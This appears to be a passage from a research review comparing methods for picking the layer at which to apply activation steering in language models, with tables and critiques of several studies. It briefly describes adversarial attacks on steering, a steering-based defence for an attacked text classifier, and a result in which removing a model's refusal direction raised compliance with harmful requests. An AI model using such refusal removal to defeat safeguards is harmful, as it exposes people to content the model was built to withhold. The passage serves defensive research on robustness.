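A d′ of 1.7 gives a D of 0.42, and a d′ of 5 gives 0.86. Since D always rises with d′, the two rank layers identically if both use the same hidden states. (*TopoSteer* first rescales each coordinate, which can change the order.) The experiments covered five models and six personality traits, with about 700 question pairs for computing the vectors and 100 test questions per trait. The table gives the average probability of the answer that matches the trait after steering at one layer:

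| Model | No steering | Random layer | Highest D | LayerNavigator (D + C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7% | 70.5% | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Llama-8B | 77.6% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 81.3% |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3% | 63.9% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 85.6% |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7% | 83.1% | 82.8% | 83.4% |

Choosing the layer by D alone beat choosing one at random in two of the five models. In three models the difference was only about 0.3 points in either direction, and in Qwen-3B steering at the layer with the highest D was worse than not steering. LayerNavigator beat the random layer in every model, though by just 0.02 points in Qwen-7B. Considering the consistency of displacements as well as separation therefore seems to help in choosing a layer.

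Nearly the same ranking recovered 83% of the gain in one study and did no better than chance in the other. Different steering strengths are a likely reason, along with the different layer ranges. Hundia and colleagues tried five strengths at each layer and kept the best, while *TopoSteer* used a strength of 1 throughout. Neither D nor d′ measures how long a vector must be to change the output. A layer can separate the classes well but need a vector three times as long as the mean difference, so it would fail a test at strength 1. The two results are also compatible if most layers between 10 and 31 steer fairly well at their best strength.

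*TopoSteer* instead treats each pair's displacement as a point and scores a layer by the total length of the shortest network of straight lines that connects the points. The layer with the greatest length ranks first. If the class means stay fixed while individual examples differ more, this length increases and D falls, so the two scores can rank layers in opposite orders.

There is no obvious reason why steering with the average displacement should work well when the displacements are widely spread. Robertson and colleagues did the opposite, narrowing their search to layers where the displacements pointed in similar directions. The results are also mixed. Over 15 comparisons with one, two or three steered layers, the standard version of the new score beat LayerNavigator seven times, lost seven times and tied once. A variant that gives every displacement the same length won ten times and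 lost four. This is awkward for the argument behind the score, which is that the displacements' lengths contain useful information.

Separability may be more useful for ruling out layers than for choosing the best one. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong et al., 2025) uses each layer's mean difference as a classifier and steers at every layer where its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, exceeds 0.7. One of the paper's tasks was classifying text messages as spam, although it used models that generate text. The method also adjusts the steering strength for each input, so the filter's contribution can't be isolated from its results. On spam, the method scored higher than fixed-strength steering in three of the six models, lower in two and the same in one.

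### Alignment with the model's output

Billa proposes a measure called linear accessibility, which, unlike the separability scores, also uses the model's output matrix. He applies the logit lens at every layer to prompts whose correct continuation is a single token, such as "Paris is the capital of", and calculates the share of prompts for which that token ranks first. The measure requires no training and little computation beyond one forward pass per prompt.

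For 24 controlled pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia, peak accessibility across layers predicted how well the concept could be steered, with rank correlations from 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Across the layers for a single concept, accessibility and steering effect correlated at 0.63 to 0.92. Both tend to rise with depth, which inflates these correlations. With depth held constant, the combined correlation in one model was 0.51, so accessibility still helped identify the better layers.

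Part of the correlation across concepts comes from those with almost no accessibility, which hardly steer. Without them, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two smaller models but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three. Positive versus negative sentiment was one of the weaker concepts in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B. Its accessibility peaked at 0.13, and steering raised the target word's probability by only 0.02.

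The output matrix converts the steering vector into word scores. If the target word gets a high score, adding the vector raises that word's probability. The measure therefore needs single-token answers. Hundia and colleagues point out that free text and behaviours such as sycophancy or hallucination have no single correct token.

Billa also tested the rule that the students used. He trained logistic regression probes on Gemma-2-2B and found that they were more than 93% accurate at every layer for all five of his main kinds of prompt. He then compared steering at the layer with the highest probing accuracy with steering at the truly best layer, for the three kinds that had enough examples:

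| Prompts | Rise in target probability at the probe-best layer | Rise at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences (days, months, letters) | 0.004 | 0.350 |
| Geography | 0.034 | 0.084 |
| Arithmetic | 0.113 | 0.130 |

He concludes that trained probes are uninformative about steering, because logistic regression can separate almost any two groups in 2,304 dimensions. The table supports this for sequences but hardly for arithmetic, where steering at the layer the probe picked achieved 87% of the best effect. The groups were also very unequal. For sequences, the target word, "November", was the answer to only ten of the 433 prompts. If the probes separated those ten from the rest, as his description suggests, a probe that always answered "not November" would be 98% accurate. The experiment mainly shows that probe accuracy can't be used to rank layers once it is near its maximum.

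In another experiment in the same paper, steering did have more effect at layers with higher separability. Billa measured how well the refusal direction in a 16-layer chat model separated 40 harmful requests from 40 harmless ones, then subtracted it at eight of the layers. The correlation between separation and the rise in compliance was 0.945. The groups were equal in size and separation ranged from 65% to almost 100%, so the score could distinguish the layers.

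### Choosing a layer from attacked text

Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested layer selection under the kind of attack that the students used. They altered personality questions with TextFooler and two other attacks, then recomputed the steering vectors and LayerNavigator's scores from the altered questions. They report that the selected layer moved by up to 17 positions, though some of their averages over the three attacks reach 20. These largest shifts occurred with vectors based on principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. With mean-difference vectors, the average shift was between 0.7 and 6.7 layers in the nine combinations of model and trait in their main results.

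On unaltered questions, with the mean difference, LayerNavigator chose a layer within one of the best layer in seven of the nine combinations. On the altered questions, the distance usually grew. In one 14-billion-parameter model, it rose from one or two layers to 9, 15 and 17 for the three traits. LayerNavigator's choice had moved by only one to five layers on average, so the best layer must have moved much further. However, steering had become weak on the altered questions and differed little between layers, so which layer came out best was partly a matter of chance.

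Le and Le's attacks are designed to stop a vector for some other trait from working, whereas the vector in the students' defence is meant to remove the attack itself. Le and Le's result still suggests that a layer chosen with one set of texts may be wrong for another. If a defender tunes the layer on TextFooler, a new attack could change both how the layers rank by separability and which layer works best for subtraction.

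### Towards one answer or towards the right one

These experiments also differ in what the vector had to do. Wang and colleagues pushed every text towards joy, and Billa raised the probability of one chosen word. In a sentiment classifier, the equivalent would be a vector that pushes every review towards "positive", which a defender should avoid. Choosing a layer by linear accessibility may even favour such vectors, because the score is higher where the hidden states line up with the output. A defender could compute a version of this score by applying the classifier's output head to the classification token at each layer. A high score would show that the sentiment is easy to change at that layer, but not that a single vector can correct both kinds of error there.

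*TopoSteer* and Hundia and colleagues use a task closer to the defence's. The answer that expresses the behaviour is A (or Yes) for half of their questions and B (or No) for the other half, so a vector that only favours one answer helps on half of the questions and hurts on the rest. A successful vector must change a property that later layers combine with the question, much as the defence must raise the scores of some reviews and lower those of others. There is some evidence for d′ and LayerNavigator on this kind of task, but little for D alone at a fixed strength.

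The distances between peaks also shrink with the size of the network. Seven to ten layers in models with 28 to 36 layers correspond to about three in a classifier with 12. Whether that matters depends on how quickly the repair rate falls away from its peak. Suppose the probe-best layer is three layers from the best layer, which repairs 80% of attacked reviews. The rule works well if the probe-best layer repairs 78% and badly if it repairs 40%. The distance is three layers in both cases, so it can't distinguish them, but the recovered share that Hundia and colleagues use can.

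A direct test on an attacked text classifier could use the same measure. At each of the 12 layers, the defender would record probing accuracy, d′ along the mean difference and LayerNavigator's score. The defender would then find the layer's best repair rate over several strengths, using the lower of the two labels' rates. The benchmark would be the average result of a layer picked at random. One classifier would not be enough, because with 12 layers the rank correlation between a score and the repair rate has to reach about 0.59 before chance is unlikely to explain it, even if neighbouring layers were independent. Repeating the test on several fine-tuned classifiers and more than one attack would show whether the layer with the highest probing accuracy consistently beats a random one.
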